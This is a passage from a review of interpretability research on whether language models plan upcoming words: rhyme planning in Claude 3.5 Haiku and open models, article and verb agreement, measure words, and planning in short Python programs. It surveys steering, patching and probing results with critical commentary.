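Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. For the other half, they suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some words or that the model may not always plan. The first explanation is plausible given how much the transcoder leaves unexplained, but the evidence doesn't rule out the second. The result also doesn't establish that Haiku plans half its rhymes, because finding a feature doesn't show that the model uses it, and the researchers tested only some cases in detail.

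Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they selected their examples. Attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published cases as "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They say a person needs a few hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, which helps explain why they published so few cases. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually try an intervention at several layers and report the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to test whether a feature can influence the output, but it makes the effects look stronger than they would at a typical layer.

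Maar and colleagues object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. Jacopin notes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the steering-location experiment from end to end. Other researchers can look for the same mechanism in open models, but not finding it there wouldn't show that the result for Haiku was wrong.

The choice of poem raises a separate problem. Nainani and colleagues don't count a feature as evidence of planning if the later word already appears in the prompt, because the model may only be attending to the earlier mention. "Rabbit" isn't in the prompt, but "carrot" is, and the two words are so strongly associated that "carrot" alone might activate the "rabbit" feature. Even in unaltered runs, Haiku wrote lines such as "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it", which mention the animal at the start. An active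 "rabbit" feature at the line break could therefore mean that the next line will be *about* a rabbit, not that it will end with the word.

The interventions partly answer this. Suppressing the feature cut lines ending in "rabbit" from 22% to 2%, yet one of the resulting lines was "The rabbit knew he really craved it". That line kept the topic but changed the ending, so the feature seems to affect the ending in particular. The doubt also doesn't apply to the poem about the moon, where the injected word, "green", had no connection with the prompt. It's still uncertain why the "rabbit" feature was active, because of "carrot", but the interventions show that a word represented at the line break can shape the line that follows.

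### One line ahead

Haiku predicts "rabbit" six tokens after the line break, but it can plan further ahead than that. Given a first line about boxes of books, and with "rabbit" injected, the model wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit." The injected word comes twelfth, and the model prepares for it with "hop" five words earlier. In both cases, the model planned one line ahead.

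Anthropic describes Haiku as planning "many words ahead", which is fair for a line of verse. But all the experiments concerned the end of the next line. In a poem with alternating rhymes, the model would have to keep track of one rhyme sound while finishing a line with another, and Anthropic didn't test whether Haiku prepares a rhyme that far in advance.

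## Planned rhymes in open models

Three studies from 2026 looked for planned rhymes in open models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called planning "a universal mechanism". Hanna and Ameisen traced couplets in Alibaba's Qwen3 models and found that even the larger ones seldom plan far ahead. Ma and Rui examined 14 models from three families and found that only one, Gemma-3-27B, used rhyme information stored at the line break.

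The studies' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Much of the conflict arises because researchers changed different positions and used different tests of whether the words before a rhyme help set it up.

### Changing the rhyme at the end of the first line

The method of Maar and colleagues needs no transcoder. They chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ing" or "-ight", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they ran it on 85 lines of each kind and averaged the hidden states at one position and layer. They then added a multiple of the difference to the state of a new line:

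$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + 1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{-ight}} - \bar h_{\text{-ing}}\big)$$

If one of the numbers in the state averages 2 in "-ing" lines and 4 in "-ight" lines, steering toward "-ight" raises it by 3, which is 1.5 times the difference between the averages. Averaging over many lines cancels most of what is particular to each line, so the difference should mainly represent the rhyme. The researchers changed the state at only one position, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. The model then wrote the second line as usual.

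Given "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", for example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models. Most of them produced the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly anyway. These are best-case results, because for each pair of rhymes the researchers used the layer and position with the largest effect.

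Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 models by changing features at the end of a couplet's first line. They suppressed the features for that line's rhyme sound and activated those from another couplet at seven times their original strength. In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of the second lines then rhymed perfectly with the new sound, and up to 60% at least shared its vowel. Without steering, the 14B model rhymed perfectly about 60% of the time.

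Ma and Rui used activation patching with five pairs of first lines. The last words in each pair had related meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear" or "bliss" and "joy", so a change of topic was unlikely to cause any change of rhyme. When they replaced the state at "fright" with the one at "fear", the second line became "and hoped that someone would appear".

The table gives the percentage of second lines that took the other prompt's rhyme after the states at one position were replaced in every layer. Each figure comes from 100 samples.

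| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
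| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

All three methods can therefore change the second line's rhyme by changing the model's state at the end of the first line, at least in models that rhyme reasonably well. But this doesn't show that the models plan, because changing the state at the last word is much like changing the word itself. A model could write most of the second line without representing any rhyme, then use the stored sound of the first line's last word to pick a word that sounds similar. If researchers had changed that sound from "-ing" to "-ight", the model would rhyme with "-ight", so steering would work perfectly even without planning.

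Maar and colleagues nevertheless count successful steering as evidence of forward planning, as do Hanna and Ameisen. This fits their definitions of planning if the sound of the first line counts as a representation of the coming rhyme. But the claim that a model plans is then very weak, because any model that can rhyme has to keep that sound somewhere.

### Looking back for the rhyme

Qwen3 models seem to rhyme mostly by looking back at earlier text. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines, then had the models complete the couplets. One couplet from the 14B model was "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". For up to 100 successful couplets per model, they built attribution graphs that trace backwards from the rhyming word.

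The larger models begin the second line with little sign of planning. Late in the line, features that represent the approaching end of a line of verse become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark that a line has ended. The heads copy features for the "-ayed" sound from there to the current position. The "-ayed" features stay active until the model writes a rhyming word, in this case "laid", and end-of-line features then make the model stop.

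To test this account, the researchers strengthened the "near the end" features early in the line, and all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the same features in these models cut the rate of correct rhymes to below 20% on couplets that they had all rhymed correctly before, and the text remained fluent.

The graphs don't explain attention, so the researchers tested that step separately. They found the five heads whose attention to the first line fell most when the "near the end" features were suppressed. Redirecting only those five heads to the start of the text also made rhymes much rarer, though suppressing the features had a larger effect.

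Nainani and colleagues found something similar when Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "a crunchy habit". One group of features contributing to "habit" represented sounds such as "et", and the other represented compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Features that promoted "habit" itself affected the output only at the last step. This result comes from a single couplet, but it is consistent with the model combining sound and theme when it has to produce the rhyme.

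Ma and Rui's probes also fit this account. They predicted the coming rhyme word well from the last word of the first line and from the line break, but much less well from the first few tokens of the second line. Replacing the states at those second-line tokens never changed the rhyme. The information seems to stay at the end of the first line until the model retrieves it. If the model chose its rhyme early and carried it from word to word, the states at the second-line tokens should contain it.

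### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

A line break has no sound, so any rhyme information there must come from earlier positions. Ma and Rui compared how well probes could predict the rhyme word from the line break and from the first token after it. In Gemma-3, the largest difference in accuracy between the two positions at any layer rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, this difference was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

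Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the rhyme information at the line break. Replacing the state there changed its rhyme in 67% of samples, compared with 0% to 7% in the other 13 models. A simple probe could also read the rhyme from the state at the line break in Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B, but replacing that state had almost no effect.

In Gemma-3-27B, the position that controls the rhyme changes partway through the network, a shift the researchers call a handoff. Replacing the last word's state in one layer at a time had a strong effect on the rhyme in early layers and much less after about layer 30 of 62. Replacing the line break's state had little effect in early layers and the largest effect in layer 33, where it changed the rhyme 63% of the time.

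In layers 28 to 30, attention heads at the line break copy the rhyme from the last word, which explains both halves of the pattern. If researchers change the line break in layer 10, the edit is lost because these heads later bring in the original rhyme from the unchanged last word. Changing the last word in layer 35 is too late, since the line break already holds a copy of the original rhyme. In Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B, the last word kept its effect throughout the network because later positions continued to read the rhyme from there.

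To find the heads responsible, Ma and Rui ranked them by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word. Three heads gave it at least 95% of their attention. Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads at the line break had almost no effect, but replacing those of the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples.

In a stricter test of the route, they changed only the state at the last word, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unaltered run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, which was 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state in the best layer. Heads chosen at random had no effect, and neither did the MLPs at the line break.

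These results come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each. In layer 33, the effect ranged from 40% for one pair to 90% for another, and the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 48% to 78%. The result for the five heads is even less certain, because the researchers tried several numbers of heads on the same five pairs and five worked best. Another set of couplets might give a slightly different group of heads.

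The handoff itself has much better support. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors, using ten rhyme sounds and 100 training prompts for each. Steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma 3 27B produced the target rhyme 85% to 95% of the time, but steering at the line break still had no effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama-3 70B. Maar and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 27B at the line break, using their own prompts.

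### Gemma 2 9B and the question of a relay

Gemma 2 9B, an open model that Ma and Rui didn't test, also has this mechanism. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break. Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B recover 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. They carry the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second, whereas the five heads in Gemma-3-27B bring it to the line break.

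One of the four couplets behind those percentages shows what they measure. After "And stood for years, enduring", the model normally continued with "every trick", but when steered towards "-ain" it continued with "sun and rain". The researchers compared the scores of "sun" and "every" as the next word. The score of "sun" was 2.6 lower without steering and 5.48 higher with it. When they left out the steering and gave only the two heads their steered outputs, "sun" was 4.61 ahead. The heads therefore recovered

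$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} = \frac{7.21}{8.08} \approx 89\%$$

of the effect. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn what the heads have copied into predictions of particular words.

The line break might still be only a relay, holding a copy of the first line's sound that the model looks up late in the second line, just as other models look up the last word. This would fit the findings that three of the five heads in Gemma-3-27B attend almost entirely to the last word and that the MLPs at the line break contribute nothing measurable to the handoff. Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, so their experiments don't show whether the stored sound affects the words before it.

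Gemma 2 9B seems to do a little more than copy the rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues found a feature in the model that is active on words rhyming with "night". In couplets with that rhyme, it was also active at the first line break but not at the second. Both line breaks follow an "-ight" word, so automatic copying should have activated it at both. The model apparently stores the sound only when a rhyme is still to come. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not especially active at either line break, which fits the failure of steering there.

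Gemma 3 27B can also plan a rhyme without the line break. The researchers prevented all later positions from attending to the last word, the line break, or both. With both blocked, the model could no longer rhyme well. With only one blocked, it still rhymed and wrote lines that led up to the rhyme, though it did this best with access to both. The model evidently has two routes for the same information. This may be why steering at the line break worked slightly less well than steering at the last word, since the original rhyme could still get through from the last word.

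### Whether earlier words lead up to the rhyme

A model that plans backwards from a rhyme should choose earlier words that lead naturally to it. Maar and colleagues tested for this, as did Hanna and Ameisen, but their results differed.

Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test. They take a completed couplet and remove the first line and the last word. If the second line is "And stood for years, enduring every trick", the model has to continue "And stood for years, enduring every" with no indication that it comes from a poem. If it often produces a word ending in "-ick", the remaining words must make that rhyme more likely. The researchers compared this rate with how often rhymes from the other groups appeared by chance.

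The original rhyme returned more often than chance in all 23 models. When the models completed lines they had written under steering, with the first line and the last word removed, they returned to the target rhyme about as often as they normally returned to the original one, so steering had also changed earlier words in the line. In Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break gave similar results to steering at the last word.

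Hanna and Ameisen left the first line unchanged and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme. They gave the model two versions of the second line, the original and the one it had written under steering, each without its last word. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after both. If the steered version had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original.

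The researchers also gave the models the steered version with steering turned off. In nearly 60% of cases, the models produced the original rhyme, so the altered words alone did not force the new one. After the original version, they produced the original rhyme almost every time. That could mean the original words fit that rhyme better, but this figure is inflated because the researchers had selected couplets in which the models rhymed correctly.

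Both results can be right because the tests give the model different information. In regeneration, the model has only the second line, so even a weak hint raises the rate. In the other test, the model can also attend to the first line, where the new rhyme is strongly active, so the words in between raise the rate only if they add to that effect. Suppose "Soaring above bathed in a golden" leads to an "-ight" word 30% of the time on its own, and the original words do so 5% of the time. Regeneration would show a large difference. With "-ight" activated in the first line, both versions might reach 40%, and the difference would disappear.

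Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, since Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3. The difference in methods may matter. Maar and colleagues steered with average states, while Hanna and Ameisen changed individual features and say they found only some of the features related to rhyme.

The regeneration test can exaggerate planning, however, partly because the subject of the first line influences the second. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", Qwen3 14B wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit." The words "grows in tender" might lead to "fruit" even without the first line, but the model could have written about growth because the first line mentions roots, without having planned the ending. This is less of a problem for steered lines, because their first lines were written for a different rhyme. The steering vector could still carry some of the subject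 matter if many of the lines ending in "night" or "light" were about darkness.

Regeneration also doesn't show *when* the rhyme begins to influence the line. If its influence begins only three words before the end, the model can still choose "in a golden" to lead up to "light". This is backward planning over a few tokens rather than a whole line. The circuit in Qwen3 would allow it, since Hanna and Ameisen define "near the end" features as those most active two to four tokens before a line break.

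The four couplets from Gemma 2 9B give a rough idea of how far ahead the model plans. The researchers picked places near the middle of the second line where steering had a large effect, and the steered and unsteered versions diverge there, one to four words before the rhyme. "Where true joy will sing" and "bathed in golden light" differ from the first word onward. In an example from Gemma 3 27B, steering changed the line's most likely second word from "it" to "all", although the overall probabilities had barely changed by that point.

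Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens a steered line shared with the original before the two diverged. In the 8B and 14B models, steering made the lines diverge earlier than random sampling did. But an early change needn't be preparation for the rhyme, since strong steering can alter a line in ways unrelated to its ending.

Together, the two tests support a modest form of backward planning, in which the last few words of a line often depend on its rhyme. They don't show an open model choosing an ending at the line break and writing the whole line towards it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku could when researchers injected a word. Planning is "universal" in these models only if the term includes preparing a few words ahead or storing a sound that the model later looks up.

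### Planning a particular word

Most of these experiments concern a rhyme sound, which many words share. A plan for one particular word would be closer to what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku.

Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between two rhyming words, "night" and "light". They made the steering vectors from first lines that strongly suggested one of the words and applied them at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". This changed the probability of the chosen ending by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

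The larger effect in Gemma 3 27B is suggestive, but it comes from a single prompt. First lines that call for "night" are also likely to be about the night, so the vector may have steered the subject of the second line, which then led to the ending.

Hanna and Ameisen found more direct signs of word-level planning in Qwen3 14B, though over a shorter distance. In a small minority of couplets, the graphs contained "say X" features, which promote one specific word and become active shortly before the model writes it. These features often occurred with rhymes that need a little preparation, such as "in the night", where a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote the phrase.

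The researchers tested whether such features could produce the words leading up to X by strengthening the features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. Strengthening the "night" feature changed a story in which a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it" to one in which she "saw a cat in the night". Strengthening the "dream" feature often led to phrases such as "recurring dream" or "American dream".

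A case counted as successful if the text contained the word, stayed coherent up to that point and had changed to suit the word. Larger models did better, but even the 14B model succeeded in only about 10% of cases. Strengthening a feature too much often made the model insert the word where it didn't fit.

A familiar phrase such as "in the night" may also require little planning, because a model could learn it as a unit. Hanna and Ameisen see the features as part of a mechanism that is only starting to develop at this size. However, the same 14B model reliably prepares for a word when it only has to choose "a" or "an" beforehand.

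### Size, model family and instruction tuning

Larger models generally rhyme better, and most measures of planning rise with size. But size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break. Gemma 2 9B does, while Gemma-3 12B, Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B don't. Within the Gemma families, the effect seems to require a minimum size. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the line break has no causal effect in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B.

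Something about how Google designed or trained these models is probably responsible, but nobody has identified it. One candidate is how the models divide text into tokens. In Ma and Rui's prompts, Gemma treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge them into one. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate the two and show no effect. Maar and colleagues also used first lines with no comma at the end, and still found a strong effect only in the two Gemma models.

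A model without a line-break effect isn't necessarily worse at rhyming or at preparing for a rhyme. Replacing the last word's state changed the rhyme about as reliably in Llama-3 3B as in Gemma-3-27B. Models with the more elaborate circuit have higher planning scores, but Maar and colleagues leave open whether the circuit contributes to those scores.

Instruction tuning, further training to follow requests, also raised these scores. Tuned models rhymed more consistently than their base versions, and steering them changed more of the words before the rhyme. This could mean that tuning strengthens planning, but all the measures also correlate with how well a model rhymes. A tuned model may instead recognise more often that it should write a couplet, and so use an ability it already had.

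Steering at the line break worked in both the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so at least that mechanism doesn't depend on tuning. Nainani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from programming tasks, where the base version of Gemma-2-2B already planned, though less effectively than the tuned version.

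## Planning a few tokens ahead in grammar, answers and code

Few texts rhyme, but grammar often makes a word depend on the one after it. A model writing "an accountant" or "a therapist" needs some information about the noun before it writes the article. These cases are easier to study than couplets because the later word allows only one correct choice of the earlier one.

The early paper *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* traced GPT-2 Large's choice between "a" and "an" to a single neuron in one MLP. After a sentence about picking a pear, the prompt continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", and the model gave "an" a probability of 64%. With "lemon" instead of "apple", it preferred "a". Setting the neuron to its apple-prompt value while the model processed the lemon prompt recovered half of the difference between the articles' scores. The neuron raises the score of "an", but it remained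 unclear how the model anticipated "apple". GPT-2 Large chose "an" only about 1,500 times in a collection of texts where the word occurred 12,000 times.

### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied the missing step in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and put one completed example before each. The answer needed "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they measured how often the model wrote each article when it was the correct one (recall).

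Every model had a recall above 80% for "a", but only the 14B model did for "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models fell in between.

Attribution graphs for the 14B model show how it gets "an" right. At the word "is", features for accountants are already active. They activate features that promote words beginning with "acc", which activate features that promote "an". As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for the planned word represent the word in general and are also active outside planning.

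To test this account, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features at "is". Setting the features to zero where a model had chosen correctly made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five where a model had chosen wrongly made "an" much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. Strengthening randomly chosen features didn't help.

Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". The models seem to write "a" by default and to need the noun only for "an". The experiment is therefore evidence of backward planning for "an", but a model could correctly write "a" before "therapist" without planning anything.

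The accountant feature might also favour "an" directly, if the direction it adds to the hidden state resembles the one for "an". Hanna and Ameisen checked this by changing the planning features while holding all other features at their original values, which blocks indirect effects. The effects became much weaker, and strengthening the planning features now lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Much of the influence therefore passes through other features, such as those that promote "an".

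A further experiment supports this. When the researchers strengthened the same planning features while the models continued children's stories, the models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. A noun's features apparently affect the choice of article only when the sentence already needs one.

### Why small models write "there are 1 dog"

The second task combines grammar with subtraction. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is" and then "1". Hanna and Ameisen generated 360 such problems with different numbers and animals. All the models wrote "are" correctly when the answer was more than one, but their accuracy on "is" varied.

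| Qwen3 model | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Rarely or never |
| 4B | Sometimes | Slightly below chance |
| 8B | Sometimes | Always |
| 14B | More than 80% of the time | Always |

The small models can do the subtraction. When the researchers supplied the verb, these models almost always gave the right number, even if the verb was wrong and the result was "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models were much less accurate after a wrong verb. When the verb was "is" but the right answer was more than 1, they tended to write "1" to agree with the verb.

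A model can make this mistake because the verb comes one token before the number. It can write the more common verb by default and only then finish the subtraction. To write "is", it must compute the answer one token earlier, and the answer must also influence the verb.

A model that fails to write "an" could lack either an active representation of the upcoming noun or a working connection from the noun to the article. Hanna and Ameisen counted active planning features for "a" and "an". The two smallest models had very few. The 4B and 8B models had many when they correctly wrote "an" and far fewer when they didn't, while the 14B model had many in both cases. Strengthening the features made the 4B and 8B models write "an" more often, so their connection from noun to article seems to work when the noun is active enough. Strengthening the number features similarly helped models that had failed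 to write "is".

Training may do little to correct this. Hanna and Ameisen point out that during ordinary training, the text supplies the correct "an" whatever the model predicted. The model loses some accuracy on that token but never continues from its own mistake.

### Spanish gender and Chinese measure words

The same approach worked poorly in Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender. After a description of a sea animal with eight tentacles, for example, the model should write "el pulpo" (the octopus). No Qwen3 model had a recall above 60% for the feminine article "la", and changing planning features had little effect. The models had few such features on these prompts, and some were active on the English word for the noun, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen3's Spanish is too weak.

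Gender may also be harder to use than sound. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, studied German articles, which depend on both gender and case. They calculated which weights would have to change to swap one article for another in a particular gender and case, such as "der" for "die". Applying that change often affected articles in unrelated genders and cases too, and they concluded that models partly rely on memorised associations. If Spanish works similarly, a model that has planned a noun may have no general representation of gender to help it select the article. But the noun was already in the models' input when they chose the article, so the study doesn't test planning.

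Qwen3 did better in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English does in "two loaves of bread". The measure word depends on the noun, so horses take *pǐ*, cattle *tóu* and birds *zhī*. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that stopped just before the measure word, then replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest. Blocking indirect effects roughly halved the success rate. The direct effect that remained may occur because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

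### Whether "an accountant" is one phrase

The model might store "an accountant" as a single phrase and write "an" as the start of it, without planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that "there is 1 dog left" is an unlikely phrase to store, yet the models choose its verb in much the same way. This makes planning more plausible for "an accountant" too, but doesn't test it directly.

Better evidence comes from words that no model has seen. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) first looked in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, for a direction $d$ that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest. They trained a classifier only on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". Across three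 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the classifier was right on 129 of 132 exceptions.

They then made 500 artificial embeddings $z$ that resembled those of real words. Using a $d$ of length one, they removed whatever each embedding contained along that direction and put back a chosen amount $\alpha$:

$$z(\alpha) = z - (z \cdot d)\,d + \alpha d$$

For example, if an embedding has 3 units along $d$ and $\alpha$ is 5, the new one has 5 units along $d$ and is otherwise unchanged. They put each invented word in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a [word]" and asked for a translation. The Chinese does not indicate which English article to use. After "I saw", all three models strongly preferred "a" when the invented word had the typical value for a consonant, and preferred "an", though less strongly, when it had the typical value for a vowel.

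The models couldn't have stored a phrase containing a word that had never existed. Kim and Lee also decoded the next word from the position where the models pick the article, and found that the choice of article depends on how that word sounds. Real phrases such as "an hour" may still have stored representations, but the models can choose an article without them.

These models have at most 3 billion parameters, yet the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models often failed to write "an". The translation prompt is probably easier because it already contains the noun, so the model only has to anticipate that the noun comes next. With "Someone who handles financial records", the model must also work out the noun from a description, one token before writing it.

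### Changing the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested article choice in the same 23 models they had used for rhymes. They chose ten pairs of nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale", and steered each pair in both directions, which they counted as 20 pairs. For each noun, they used 13 questions to make the steering vector and five to test it. They also wrote seven neutral questions per pair that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

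Researchers steered the models at one position near the end of the question, using the layer and position that worked best. The best position was usually the last word and sometimes the question mark. Steering made the target noun more common in the answers, and in all 23 models the balance between "a" and "an" shifted toward the article that fits that noun.

When a question strongly suggested the original noun, steering produced the target far less often than a question written for the target did. Steering worked better on neutral questions. Maar and colleagues think the information about the answer is probably spread over several positions and layers, so changing one position or layer replaces only part of that information.

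Another possible explanation for the article result is that the steering vector changed the article directly, and the noun changed as a result. The vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of questions, which may include a preference for one article. A vector that only favoured "a" would also produce more answers with "heart", because "eye" can't follow "a".

A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B addressed this problem with subtraction questions. One was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer began "Now there". Steering from "3" towards "1" at the question mark made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time on this question. When the researchers instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never wrote "1". So the steering must have changed the model's answer as well as its verb.

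But this question was exceptional. On average, steering from "3" towards "1" changed the verb only 9.4% of the time and the number 9.0%. Steering from "1" towards "3" changed the verb to "are" 53% of the time, but never changed the number to "3". A vector that represented only "plural", and no particular number, would have had the same effect. The experiment gives one good example of a planned answer controlling the verb, and some evidence that the verb can also change independently of that answer.

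The mechanism for answers also differs from the one for rhymes. In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that carry a rhyme into the second line contribute little when the model answers a question. A different head, in layer 39, seems particularly important for answers, and most of the relevant computation happens in later layers.

### Planning in short programs

Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in code, where a line often depends on a function or number that appears several tokens later. They gave 60 beginners' Python problems to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, all of which it could solve, and tested its features against two criteria.

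The first criterion, future-token encoding, requires that a later token be among those the feature most strongly promotes, which they check by applying the model's unembedding matrix to the feature's direction. The second, precursor influence, is the subtraction test from their definition of planning. Removing the feature must make the planned token disappear and change the text leading up to it. If a feature meets the first criterion but affects the output only immediately before the later token, they call this improvisation.

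A text of 100 tokens has over 40 million combinations of layer, feature and position. To make the search manageable, the researchers first found the 20,000 to 30,000 combinations that mattered most for the next token. They then grouped those that promoted the same later token and subtracted each group all at once. They left a case undecided if the later token already appeared in the prompt or if subtraction turned the output into nonsense.

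Of the 60 problems, the method identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and it gave the other 36 neither label. Gemma sometimes switched between planning and improvising within one program, and the researchers found no rule that predicted which it would use. Gemma improvised on the carrot couplet.

The clearest example is a program that arranges digits to form the largest possible number. Just before the first line of code, a feature promoting "sort" was active in layer 17. The model then wrote `digits.sort()`. Subtracting the feature made the model begin with `max_num = 0` instead and write a program that failed the tests. The choice of "digits" depends on the coming "sort", much as the choice of "an" depends on the coming "accountant".

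In another problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second value, and it continued `sorted(marks` with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Subtracting features that promote "1" made it close the bracket instead of writing the comma, which comes eight tokens before the "1". This may not show longer planning, because closing the bracket ends the expression and leaves no place for "1". Any feature that the comma depended on could therefore pass the subtraction test. Only the first criterion connects the feature to "1", and Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that for some features, only one of the ten most promoted tokens is related to the task.

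A third example can't be a plan of the kind they describe. For the task "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", they trace the plan for the "2" in the formula `n*(n+1)*(n+2)` back to the word "find". The hidden state at "find" can't depend on the word "tetrahedral", which comes later, so the feature can't contain the formula, though it may affect the program in some other way. The count of 13 may therefore include features that influence later code without representing a planned token.

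#### Before and after instruction tuning

The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 problems on which the tuned version improvised, but only seven of the 13 on which it planned. If the base model's failures were unrelated to whether the tuned version planned, all six would fall among those 13 problems only about 1% of the time. But those problems may be harder for reasons unrelated to planning.

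The base model also plans, according to the same criteria, but sometimes for the wrong token. In the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and wrote a wrong formula. Subtracting the minus-sign features led it to write the correct one. In the problem about the largest number, it planned for "max" and never sorted the digits. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of target but doesn't create the ability to plan.

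Hanna and Ameisen's comparison of base and tuned Qwen3 models fits this conclusion, but tuning didn't always help. The base models were slightly better at writing "an" when needed, while the tuned models were much better at "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to training data, since the article task resembles ordinary text and instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

### One word ahead, or a little more

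In the agreement tasks, the model's representation of the target word helps it select the form of the word immediately before. This is the shortest distance that counts as planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition. The distance is only slightly longer in the "sort" example, where a dot separates "digits" and "sort". Planning across the eight tokens between the comma and the "1" would be a longer-range example, but the evidence for it is weaker.

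Hanna and Ameisen found much less evidence of planning when they tested a longer distance. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. They then replaced the hidden states at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model wrote that other animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept its original choice. Information about the original animal could still have reached the sentence from earlier positions, as it does for rhymes in many models. But the sentences also showed little sign of preparing for a particular animal. For example, one introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives fit many other animals.

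In code, probes can predict outcomes much further ahead, though this doesn't necessarily show planning. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, trained probes on models that edit real software over dozens of steps, each of which can include reasoning, an edit or a test. The probes did better than chance at predicting, up to about 25 steps ahead, whether the program would work. Silva and colleagues interpret this as anticipation of future programs, but a model could produce the same result without having planned any particular edit. Half of the runs contained no more than two edits, so the program 25 steps later may often be the one already in place. A probe could also succeed by detecting that a task is easy.

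## Tasks where the required lookahead is known

In some puzzles, a network can get the first move right only if it has already worked out a known number of later moves. Researchers can therefore count how far ahead it has looked, whereas in verse and prose they have to infer it.

### The path-star graph

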